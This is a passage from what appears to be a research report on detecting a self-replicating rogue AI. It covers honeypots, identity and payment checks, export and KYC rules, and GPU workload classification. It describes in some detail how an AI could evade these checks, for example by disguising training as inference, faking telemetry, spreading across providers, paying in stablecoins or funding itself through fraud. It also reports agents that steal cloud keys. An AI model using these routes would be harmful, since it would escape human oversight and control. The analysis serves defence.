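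Replication itself gets the lowest feasibility rating because the evidence is mostly in private network records. An investigator working from public sources might find a new web address or security certificate, but not the transfer that created a copy. Bollinger and colleagues think the rating would rise to high if regulators could require access to those records. The interviewees preferred to look at traffic to commercial AI services, but an AI running its own weights would not need those services.

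All three experts who discussed timing were sceptical of treating round-the-clock activity as a sign of a machine. An AI could work office hours or add random pauses. One expert pointed out that an agent with no deadline might not need to disguise its timing, since it could break a job into steps that happened to run at a human pace.

The same three considered excessive thoroughness the most reliable sign. One of them suggested that a human attacker who wants to disguise code might rewrite one function and rename a few variables, whereas an AI might disguise the entire program. Thoroughness may well distinguish an AI from a person, but it is less clear that it would distinguish a rogue AI from a lawful one, which may be just as thorough.

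The ratings are expert judgements and do not include how often harmless activity produces each trace. Without that rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio or estimate the number of false alerts. The infrastructure section drew on four interviews and the behaviour section on three, so fewer than the total of 14 people assessed each trace. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate their framework on a real incident, because nobody had confirmed one.

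In an interview, one software engineer argued against looking for AI-specific traces at all, because agents increasingly use the same devices, browsers and accounts as people. The engineer said defenders should instead treat agents like human intruders and look for harmful activity. This is sensible advice for protecting a single server, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to search thousands of other servers for copies.

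### Telling AI agents from people and scripts

An observer who cannot tell an AI agent from an ordinary program has little chance of recognising a replicating one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that knowledge of attacking agents' signatures and behaviour is "almost entirely lacking". They expect these signatures to be harder to establish than those of human attackers and to become outdated sooner. Human attackers develop habits that defenders can learn, but an agent can change its methods at each step, stay below alarm thresholds, and use the same tools as a company's authorised agents. Its habits may also change whenever someone updates the model or harness.

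The most useful measurements come from honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract intruders. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives when detecting intruders in general. But nearly all intruders on the public internet are conventional programs, so finding an AI among them is again a base-rate problem.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) used two tests to find AI agents among the visitors to its decoy servers. The researchers hid instructions in the text the servers displayed. A simple script would not understand these, and a person would probably ignore them. They also timed the responses. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most scripts were as quick as the agents, so the timing test could exclude people but not scripts.

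In about three months, the servers recorded 8.1 million attempted attacks and eight possible AI agents. One followed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the totals by early 2026 were 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. That is one possible agent per 1.5 million attempts, although a single attacker can make many attempts.

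These counts probably miss some agents. In Reworr and Volkov's laboratory tests, agents using GPT-4o obeyed the best-worded hidden instructions every time. Two years later, in *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found such instructions unreliable against newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which could also use them to recognise that the server was a trap.

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that collect identifying details through an ordinary-looking form, so they don't need to trick the agent into obeying a strange command. To get the fake passwords on offer, the agent must enter the name of its model and a short justification for its request, as it might at a real company. Agents often try the names of old models first, but the first name not on a list of common false answers was correct in 89% of runs. If an agent gives no usable name, software compares its writing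 with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Other traps identified which of four harnesses the agent was using in 92% of runs, based on details such as how long the harness waited before giving up on a stalled request.

When the agents were told to give a false name, their answers were no use for identifying them, but their writing still helped. This is good evidence that agents have recognisable habits, at least for now. However, the accuracy figures measure how well one AI agent can be told from another, not how often a script or a person would be mistaken for an agent. Knowing which model is running also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a criminal and a replicating AI could run the same one.

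In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported that a probable AI agent had entered one of its decoys, which offered tools for AI agents. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the tools had no public documentation. The visitor read their descriptions, used the right one to steal fake cloud credentials, and then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of extracting data, switching to another when one failed.

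AWS concluded that the intruder was an autonomous agent by ruling out a person and a fixed script, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). A person would have needed hours to understand the tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have matched the intruder's speed, but it could not have used tools its programmer had never seen. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed its strategy. Even with this evidence, AWS had only "moderate confidence" in its conclusion. A cloud company would rarely have such a detailed record of what a customer was doing.

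Ordinary websites also have to distinguish agents from people. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared human visitors with seven AI agents that operate a web browser. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement identified all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, caught only one. The names that visitors give themselves are much less reliable. Help Net Security reports that in one week in October 2026, a program trying out stolen passwords visited an online marketplace 414,210 times under the name of a popular AI agent.

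Lawful agents are also starting to do more of what a rogue one would have to do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports figures from the security company Cequence on visits by established AI agents to its customers' websites. The agents signed in, bought something, managed an account or took some similar action in 1.4% of visits in May 2026 and 13% in November. If a replicating AI's behaviour stayed the same, an agent signing in or paying would be about a ninth as strong a warning sign in November as in May.

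### Three cases that look like replication

The definition of a signature is easiest to test on things that only resemble a replicating AI. The entries below are rough expectations, not measurements.

| Trace | Replicating AI | Lawful agent that pays its own bills | Criminal botnet using AI | Forgotten company agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs or contacts an AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active day and night | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |
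| Uses stolen keys or hijacked machines | Perhaps | No | Yes | No |
| Spreads to computers with unrelated owners | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Has a person who will answer for it | No | Yes | No | Not at first |

Suppose a company gives an agent a budget and lets it rent servers with the money it earns. Paying for a server is a trace that a replicating AI might leave, but this lawful agent is about as likely to leave it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The lawful agent might also start extra copies of itself when it is busy. The company's permission makes this acceptable, but that permission does not show up in a server's activity. The cloud provider could ask the account holder whether the activity is authorized. A reply would be some reassurance, but an AI can write a convincing email, so the provider would need a check that is harder to fake.

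A criminal botnet is harder to tell apart from a replicating AI, because it spreads without its victims' permission. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a conventional program that searches the internet for poorly protected AI servers and steals cloud credentials from them. Researchers saw it spreading from almost no addresses in late June 2026 and from about 139 a day in early July. A replicating AI looking for hardware might produce very similar traffic.

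Some criminals now use AI agents that obtain their own computing power. In Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon describes agents that stole access keys for AI models and used them to run the inference needed to find more keys. The agents then included their own working memory in requests to Amazon's decoys, revealing orders from human operators, such as which countries to work through and which targets to avoid. Without that mistake, investigators would have had much less evidence that people were in charge.

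The security company Symantec found an agent with even more freedom, whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec thought the agent's tools for finding leaked keys and open AI services pointed to "a design meant to sustain itself". But Symantec's decoy recorded the instructions without running the agent's tools, so this is evidence of what the agent's makers wanted, not of successful replication.

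For now, an observer who sees such traces should assume that criminals are responsible, because criminal botnets are common and nobody has confirmed a replicating AI. If that assumption were wrong, it would make little difference at first, since the owner of a hijacked server has to secure it in either case. The mistake would matter more later, if the police arrested the supposed operators and the copies kept spreading. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that determining whether a highly autonomous agent is under human control is an unsolved challenge.

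An employee might have set up the forgotten agent to run every night and then left the company. Nobody directs it any more, and nobody replies when the cloud provider asks about it. It is still not replicating if it stays on the computers it was given. However, Canale and Soulis point out that agents can leave behind scripts, automated tasks and sometimes further agents that no one has approved. If one of these installed the original agent on another computer without permission, that would meet the definition of autonomous replication, even though nobody had broken into a computer.

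An agent like this can also be easy to miss. Canale and Soulis's detector, which scans a computer once an hour, detected an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. Once the company has found the agent, it can look up who installed the agent and what it was allowed to do, whereas a bank or cloud provider would have to ask the company for that information.

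## New accounts, identity checks and payments

An AI that rents its hardware has to become a customer, so the companies that supply its account and handle its payments may check it before it gets a server. The evidence on how well these checks work comes from the rules for ordinary customers and from how long ordinary fraud takes to detect.

### From an email address to the first invoice

When US officials consulted cloud companies in 2021, they learned that the companies collected different information from new customers but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Many also ask for a phone number. The times below are typical of ordinary fraud.

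| Step | Who has the record | What it contains | When a bad case tends to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Email company | Time of sign-up, internet address, recovery details | Seconds if software rejects the sign-up, otherwise after a complaint |
| Phone number | Phone company or online number service | The number, its buyer, times of messages | Seconds if the number fails a check |
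| Cloud account | Cloud company | Name, contact details, internet addresses | Seconds at sign-up, otherwise after misuse |
| Payment method | Bank or card company, cloud company | Card or bank details, billing address | Seconds if the bank refuses, days to weeks if the cardholder disputes the charge |
| First invoice | Cloud company, bank | Hours used, amount owed | About a month |

While the customer waits, software can send a code to their phone and ask their bank to authorise a small charge. (An agent running Claude once tried to pay for a phone number and failed.) If a check fails, the cloud company can refuse the account before an AI copies itself onto the company's servers. But companies designed these checks to stop spam and unpaid bills, so a refused card suggests only that the customer may not pay. It doesn't show whether the customer is an AI.

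A stolen card often passes payment checks because it remains valid until its owner reports it. The owner may notice the charge within hours if the bank sends alerts, or weeks later on a statement, and card networks generally allow about 120 days for a dispute. The cloud company finds out when the bank reverses the charge, and will probably close the account and record it as card fraud.

That is too slow to stop the spread by itself. Suppose each copy pays with a different stolen card and loses its server after 30 days on average. If the number of copies doubled every three days, each copy would make about seven others before it lost its server. The first dispute would come much earlier, since any of the cardholders might complain. By the formula used earlier for the first detection, it would typically come after roughly eight days, when there would be about six copies. But that dispute would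 reveal only one stolen card, and neither the cardholder nor the bank would have any reason to look for the other five copies.

An unpaid invoice can take even longer to attract attention, because large cloud companies usually bill for usage at the end of the month and then allow time to pay. Companies that sell credit in advance do not get this warning sign, because they have no unpaid bills.

### Identity checks for computing

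Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to verify its customers' identities. Banks have long done this to hinder money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. A provider would collect a corporate customer's proof of incorporation and tax number, along with the names, birth dates, home addresses and identification numbers of its owners and key staff. It would then check these against government registries.

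Egan and Heim suggest that computing providers check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. A footnote in their paper considers an AI that seeks computing power to replicate itself. No country treats an AI as a legal person, so it would have to use a real person's identity, with or without permission, or an invented one. Models struggled with identity checks in the UK institute's 2025 tests, but those results are weak evidence about current models because models have improved so much at other tasks since then.

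The full checks would not have applied to a replicating AI. Egan and Heim wanted to monitor the development of the most powerful models, so they proposed that the checks start at the amount of computing used to train a model like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A thousand copies of a small model, each on one rented GPU, would take roughly three to six years to spend that much. They also left inference out of the scheme. They expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold, which would keep the burden on industry low.

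They did suggest combining their scheme with lighter checks on all customers, under an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The Department of Commerce proposed rules for such checks in January 2024. Even for free trials, US companies that rent out servers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to manage the account.

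The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers only. Americans would have given the same details, but the companies would not have had to verify them. A company would therefore have had to decide who was foreign from unverified information, and the Department of Commerce asked the public whether the proposed data would be enough for that.

It also asked whether customers should get access before verification was complete. A day of early access would make little difference for an AI that doubled every three days. At the 53-minute doubling time from Palisade's simulator, an AI could double 27 times in a day if it had enough money and available GPUs for all those copies.

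Some people who commented in 2021 thought such rules would fail because malicious customers knew how to avoid identity checks. But once somebody had recognised one rogue account, the records of its payment source and internet addresses might lead investigators to others. Companies would have had to keep identity records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Of the seven stages from trace to response, these records would speed up attribution more than recognition.

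Banking also shows that a legal duty can have little effect for years. The US Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report certain transactions, but Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce this requirement between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. By 2022, complying with rules against financial crime cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year.

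### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 proposal appears never to have become a rule. The latest event in Digital Policy Alert's timeline is the end of the public consultation on 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

A different US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around limits on American chips by renting them in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

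Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. One H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A replicating AI could run hundreds of copies of a small model below that level. The rule would not apply, however much processing power the AI used, if it did not appear to belong to a company from one of the listed countries.

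The rule does include a form of KYC. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from the listed countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that refusing to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. The law then presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres will probably learn more about their largest customers as a result, but they have no new reason to investigate someone renting a single GPU.

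Bills in Congress have much the same focus. The Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips through foreign clouds, had passed the House but not the Senate by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that at the start of December lawmakers were still trying to add chip and remote-access restrictions to the annual defence bill.

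The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, could be more useful for detecting a replicating AI. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Department of Commerce about suspected misuse of their services. A company would still have to notice the misuse first, and the bill's sponsors were thinking of foreign adversaries.

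The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the European Union's main proposal for cloud computing as a response to Europe's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the proposal's four assurance levels rate providers on criteria such as where they process data and who owns them. The levels do not depend on whether a provider has verified its customers. The EU hopes to adopt the law in late 2027.

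The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, imposes security and incident-reporting duties on data centres and on companies that manage other firms' computers. These duties might help reveal a break-in, but they do not require KYC checks on people who rent servers. In all three places, an ordinary cloud customer is still likely to face only the checks the cloud company chooses to make.

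### What banks see and when they report it

Banks have stricter duties than cloud companies. When a company opens an account, a US bank generally has to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. The bank must collect each person's name, birth date, address and identification number, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). A replicating AI could not open such an account without a human identity.

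Banks also look for unusual payments. A US bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more must generally send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. The report is due within 30 days of when the bank first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. These deadlines don't include the time the bank takes to notice those facts.

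If a bank noticed suspicious activity three weeks after an AI's first payment and took all 30 days allowed to report it, FinCEN would receive the report on day 51. By then, an AI doubling every three days could have doubled 17 times, to about 131,000 copies, if it had found enough money and machines. FinCEN would also have to notice the report among the more than four million it receives each year.

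Payments to run a single copy might never prompt a report. The rent for one GPU would take months to add up to $5,000, and paying a cloud company is not suspicious. A bank would have more reason for suspicion if many apparently unrelated accounts received money from one source and paid it to the same GPU provider. But if those accounts were at different banks, each bank would see only its own customer paying a bill.

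Cloud companies' billing records could fill some of the gaps. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that unusual bills and purchases of computing power could supplement network monitoring in the search for AI outside human control. They found no institution that combined these kinds of evidence for that purpose.

### Cryptocurrency payments

Cryptocurrency payments are public almost immediately. The Bitcoin network adds a group of transactions to its shared ledger about every ten minutes, and anyone can read the amounts and the sending and receiving addresses. But an address is a string of characters with no name attached. Software can create one without signing up with a company, so nobody has an opportunity to check the user's identity.

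To find the person behind an address, analysts look for groups of addresses that seem to have the same owner. They then follow the money until it reaches a business, such as an exchange, that has records of its customers' identities. How long this takes varies widely. When thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the FBI blamed North Korea within five days. After the theft of about 120,000 bitcoins from another exchange, Bitfinex, in 2016, US authorities took more than five years to arrest a couple for laundering the money. Much of the bitcoin had stayed at addresses visible on the public ledger, and investigators found the keys to it in a file in the man's cloud storage.

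In both cases, the victim knew about the theft and investigators knew which addresses to watch. A replicating AI that earned or stole small sums might not give investigators a starting point.

Figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, give a rough idea of how much illicit cryptocurrency activity remains unidentified at first. In early 2024 it estimated that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion during 2023. A year later it had identified many more such addresses and raised the estimate to $46.1 billion, so almost half of the activity it eventually classed as illicit was missing from the first count. Its initial estimate for 2025 was at least $154 billion, which will probably rise too.

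Chainalysis attributed 84% of the 2025 volume to stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. A stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze coins at an address once it has identified that address. US stablecoin issuers already had some duties to prevent money laundering, but often no explicit duty to identify customers, according to Mondaq's *Breaking News*.

In June 2026, US regulators proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to check their customers' identities. The rule would cover people who buy coins from the issuer or redeem them, but not everyone who later holds them. National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* reports that the regulators thought checking every later holder would be nearly impossible. An AI that received stablecoins for online work and spent them on a server might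 therefore never deal with the issuer. The ledger would show both payments, and the server company might have its own customer record.

Lawful AI agents already have tools for making such payments. In May 2025 the US exchange Coinbase released x402, a standard that lets a program pay for an online service as part of its request. The service replies with a price, the program's wallet sends a stablecoin payment, and the service delivers what the program asked for. The buyer needs no account or card. If server companies widely accepted payments like this, a replicating AI could skip most of the steps in the table, and fewer companies would have a chance to check it.

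### Money from fraud

An AI could pay for its computing with the proceeds of crime. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. METR estimated that if rogue agents captured 5% of this market, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

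METR's estimate may be too high for the money AIs could keep. US victims reported losses of about $2.8 billion from this kind of fraud to the FBI in 2024, and 5% of that is $140 million. METR's figure therefore depends on considerable unreported and foreign losses, which are plausible. The estimate is also based on the size of an existing criminal market, and METR did not show that an AI could capture 5% of it in competition with human criminals, or launder what it took. But even $100 million would rent roughly 5,700 to 11,400 GPUs for a year, at $1 to $2 an hour each.

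Fraud on this scale would produce thousands of complaints, but investigators could not tell from them that an AI was responsible. A company typically discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks why it has not been paid, which may be weeks after the transfer. The company then gives its bank and the police the fraudulent email and the number of the account that received the money. A human criminal would leave the same evidence, perhaps after using a lawful AI to write the email.

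The receiving account is probably the best lead. A bank opened it in somebody's name, so investigators can look for the holder and see where the money went next. A payment to a GPU provider would be unusual for this kind of fraud and might prompt further questions. If the account holder had been recruited online and had never met the person giving the orders, investigators would probably suspect an ordinary gang.

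### Accounts that have already passed the checks

Checks at sign-up can keep a copy from operating undetected at all if it needs a new account and fails to get one. If it passes the checks, the next likely warning is a disputed charge days or weeks later. The overall value of these checks therefore depends on how many copies need new accounts.

Suppose half of an AI's new copies run on newly rented servers, and the rest on stolen accounts or hijacked machines. If identity checks blocked every new rental and the AI could not make up the loss elsewhere, its doubling time would rise from three days to six. With the one-in-90 daily chance of detection used earlier, the median number of copies at first detection would fall from 15 to 8. But detection would come after 18 days instead of 12, because there would be fewer copies to notice.

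The AI might well make up for refused sign-ups by hijacking more servers or using more stolen accounts. The owner of a stolen cloud account has already supplied a real name and a working card, perhaps years ago. Repeat checks may not help much either. According to Holland & Knight, US banks have been allowed since February 2026 to skip fresh checks on the owners of a corporate customer that opens another account, unless they see a particular risk.

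If an AI uses someone else's account, the owner is the person most likely to notice something in the payment records. Someone who normally pays $20 a month would probably question a $1,400 bill that included a GPU, though perhaps not until it arrived. For a company that spends $1 million a month on computing, the same GPU would add about 0.1% to the bill.

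## Rented computing and what cloud providers can see

Monitoring by cloud companies and data centres could detect a copy sooner if it runs in someone else's account or on a machine whose normal work is well known. If a small firm that has only hosted a website starts a GPU, software can detect this within minutes. Monitoring would help much less against a copy that has opened its own account, because a cloud company can measure how hard a machine is working but usually does not know what the work is for. The evidence comes from laboratory measurements of GPUs and from cases of criminals stealing computing power.

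### What a provider can measure

A cloud company has to track its customers' use to bill them and keep its machines running. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that providers typically already collect a wide variety of high-level data on customers and their workloads (the jobs that the machines run). The table gives expectations, not measurements, of what a provider could learn about a copy of a small model on one rented GPU without opening the customer's data.

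| Measurement | What the copy would probably produce | Who else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | A steady $24 to $48 a day | Anyone who leaves a GPU running |
| Number and type of chips | One data-centre GPU | Start-ups, students, researchers |
| Hours of use | Day and night | Chatbots, long training jobs |
| Power draw | High while the model writes, low while it waits | Any AI agent |
| Traffic volume | One large download, then little | Anyone who installs an open model |
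| Communication between chips | None | Anyone with a single GPU |

After the download, the traffic would be small because text takes up little space. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day. At about four characters each, that is 20 megabytes, or roughly half a minute of high-definition video.

Communication between chips reveals more about large models. A model too big for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange data constantly. But every lawful customer running a large model produces the same kind of traffic.

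These measurements do not include the model's name, the prompts or the purpose of the work. A cloud company may be technically able to read a customer's disks or memory, but its contracts and privacy law generally bar it from doing so routinely. Ordinary encryption hides the content of a customer's internet traffic, but not its volume, timing or destination.

Confidential computing hides more from the provider, because the processor encrypts the customer's data while it is in memory. Nvidia has supported this on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The provider can still see the bill, the number of chips, the power they draw and the amount of traffic, so it would keep all the main measurements in the table. But it could no longer look inside a machine after an alert, which may be the quickest way to find out what is running there. Nvidia also turns off the GPU's detailed performance counters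 in this mode, because they could leak information about the customer's data.

The same technology lets a chip sign a statement of which software the machine loaded, a process called attestation. A lawful customer could use attestation to prove that a server was running an approved program. However, a replicating AI could load the same program, and the signed statement would not cover its prompts.

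### Telling training, inference and mining apart

Workload classification means using such measurements to work out what kind of job a machine is doing. Researchers first record measurements from many known jobs, such as training or running a model, rendering a film, or mining cryptocurrency. They then calculate features of each recording, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls, and fit a program that uses these features to classify new recordings.

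The method works because different jobs load a chip differently. When a model runs, each piece of text passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update of the model's weights. The speed of the update depends on how fast the chip can move data in memory, so the processor is briefly less busy and draws less power.

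*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies use such methods to help governments find large training runs. At the time, the best evidence was a 2022 study that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for the most advanced AI systems in working data centres.

Researchers have since tested classification on newer chips and against people trying to fool it. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU and included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped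 a probe around the power cable of a single H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU, and measured the current for five seconds at a time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check continuously whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared.

| Study | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Is the GPU training a model or doing anything else? | 98.2% accuracy; wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work |
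| Gargiulo and Kulp | Is it training, inference or work unrelated to AI? | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | Is it doing anything except the declared work? | Found all 188 hidden training sessions, after a median of 3.0 seconds; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

Classification would add almost no delay to detection. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was nearly as accurate with 5 seconds of data as with 30.

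Deliberate disguise made the classifiers less accurate. Both did worst on a light form of training hidden among stretches of inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43% of these cases when it had not been trained on the disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during each weight update raised Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate to at least 98%.

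The counter readings also have to be genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that someone who controls a machine's software could fake the readings or replay old ones. A customer who rents a whole physical server may have that much control, and so would an AI that had taken over the server. A probe on the power cable avoids the problem, but a provider would have to fit one to every GPU, and the two studies that used probes each tested only one card.

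### The same model in lawful and rogue use

All three studies focus mainly on detecting hidden training, because proposed international agreements would limit training. A replicating AI may never train a model, but it has to run one, and a large share of lawful customers also use their GPUs to run models.

Bollinger and colleagues cite projections that inference will make up roughly two thirds of all AI computing in 2026. If two thirds of lawful AI machines run inference, and so does every machine that holds a copy of a replicating AI, then finding inference on a machine multiplies the odds that it holds a copy by only 1.5, even with perfect classification.

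A finer method might identify which model is running. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that distinguished families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy but made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Even a fast, perfectly accurate version would identify only the model. A rogue copy of Qwen3.6-27B and a lawful customer's copy doing similar work differ in their prompts and in whether anyone gave permission, but they perform the same calculations on the same kind of chip, so none of these methods can tell them apart.

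Classifying workloads is more useful when the provider knows what a machine should be doing. Suppose a film studio uses its GPUs for inference in one hour out of a thousand. Detecting inference on them then multiplies the odds that they are running a copy of the AI by up to 1,000. This isn't proof, but it gives the provider a good reason to ask the studio about it.

Kimpson's method makes such comparisons automatic. The provider records the declared work, fits a statistical model to those recordings, and raises an alarm if later measurements look different. This requires no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson's experiments did not include an undeclared AI agent, but one result suggests the method might detect one. When the recordings covered only a language model writing text, the monitor flagged every period in which the model was reading prompts. A monitor that can distinguish these two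 phases may also be able to tell when a different model is running.

That sensitivity would be a nuisance in an ordinary cloud, where customers often change their work and rarely declare it. Even with fixed workloads, one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean about 270,000 a day for a provider with 100,000 GPUs. This rate is a rough guide because it comes from a single false alarm on one GPU running a very small model.

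The recordings of normal work can also include activity the monitor should catch. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss some hidden training completely, and there were no false alarms to reveal the problem. An AI that was already on a machine when the provider recorded the machine's normal work could become part of what the monitor accepts as normal. An AI with its own account would not need to hide from this method, because it could truthfully declare that it intended to run Qwen3.6-27B day and night.

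The provider's best evidence about such a customer is probably the links between accounts. If a program on one rented server opens a second account, rents a GPU and installs the same model there, and the new server then does the same, the provider may be able to see the whole chain in its records. Lawful customers also use programs to start servers, but they normally do so within one account and have little reason to open a new one each time.

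### Big clouds, small markets and private data centres

How much of this evidence one organisation holds depends on where the copy runs.

| Where the copy runs | What the observer has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest clouds | Customer records, bills, machine measurements, a security team | A reason to pick one ordinary GPU customer out of a very large number |
| Small GPU rental markets | The market has the account, the machine's owner has the measurements | Often, one place where somebody compares them |
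| Decentralised markets | A public record of payment, the owner's measurements | Often, a customer's name and a company that can close the account |
| A company's own data centre | Job records, prompts, full access to the machines | A bill or an outside observer |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to find a chain of accounts, because they can compare many customers and have staff to investigate. An AI could break the chain by renting each new server from a different company. Reuel and colleagues write that one way customers might evade classification is to split work across accounts, providers and computing clusters.

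On a market such as Vast.ai, many owners rent out their GPUs through one website. The owner of a gaming computer might notice its fan running all night, but would expect heavy use from a machine offered for rent. On decentralised markets such as Akash, software matches customers with machine owners, and customers often pay in cryptocurrency. If an owner stops a job, the customer can move to another owner's machine.

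AI developers can examine far more than any cloud company because the machines, models and prompts are all theirs. They typically also know which employee or team started each job, so a job with no owner should stand out. But their clusters are full of experimental agents that start other agents, which could make a rogue one harder to notice. Developers also receive no bill for their own GPUs that might reveal unexplained use, and an agent with wide access might be able to change the records. A developer that looked at idle GPUs only once a quarter would lose most of its advantages over a cloud company.

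### How quickly victims notice stolen computing

Criminals have long used hijacked cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. Mining resembles running a rogue copy fairly closely, because both keep a processor busy at someone else's expense. A rogue AI could also mine cryptocurrency itself, as the agent in the Alibaba case tried to do. But victims seldom publish how long a miner ran before they found it. Better data on detection times comes from cases of stolen access to AI models, a crime that the security company Sysdig calls "the new cryptomining".

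Thieves act quickly once a cloud key leaks. In an experiment that GBHackers (2025) describes, researchers published working Amazon cloud keys on sites such as GitHub. Attackers began testing them after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, from the security company Kaspersky, describes a decoy AI server that a public search engine for internet devices listed within three hours. Visitors began asking about the server's abilities an hour later.

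Victims were slower. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a separate case in which a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The eight hours are how long the thief was active, not how long the victim took to notice.

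A response in about a day is therefore the nearest thing to a measured detection time, and it comes from a single, very conspicuous theft. It also excludes any time between the leak and the heavy use. The thief in the other case spent about $125,000 an hour, at least 60,000 times the hourly rent for a single GPU. A company that notices spending on that scale within hours might not notice the rent for one GPU for months.

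Cryptocurrency mining is harder to notice than the theft of AI access on this scale. Google's researchers contrast mining's gradual use of resources with the sudden jump in charges from stolen AI access. An AI copy running on one GPU would look more like mining in this respect, so the 24-hour figure is probably too optimistic for it. Many copies in one account would be easier to notice.

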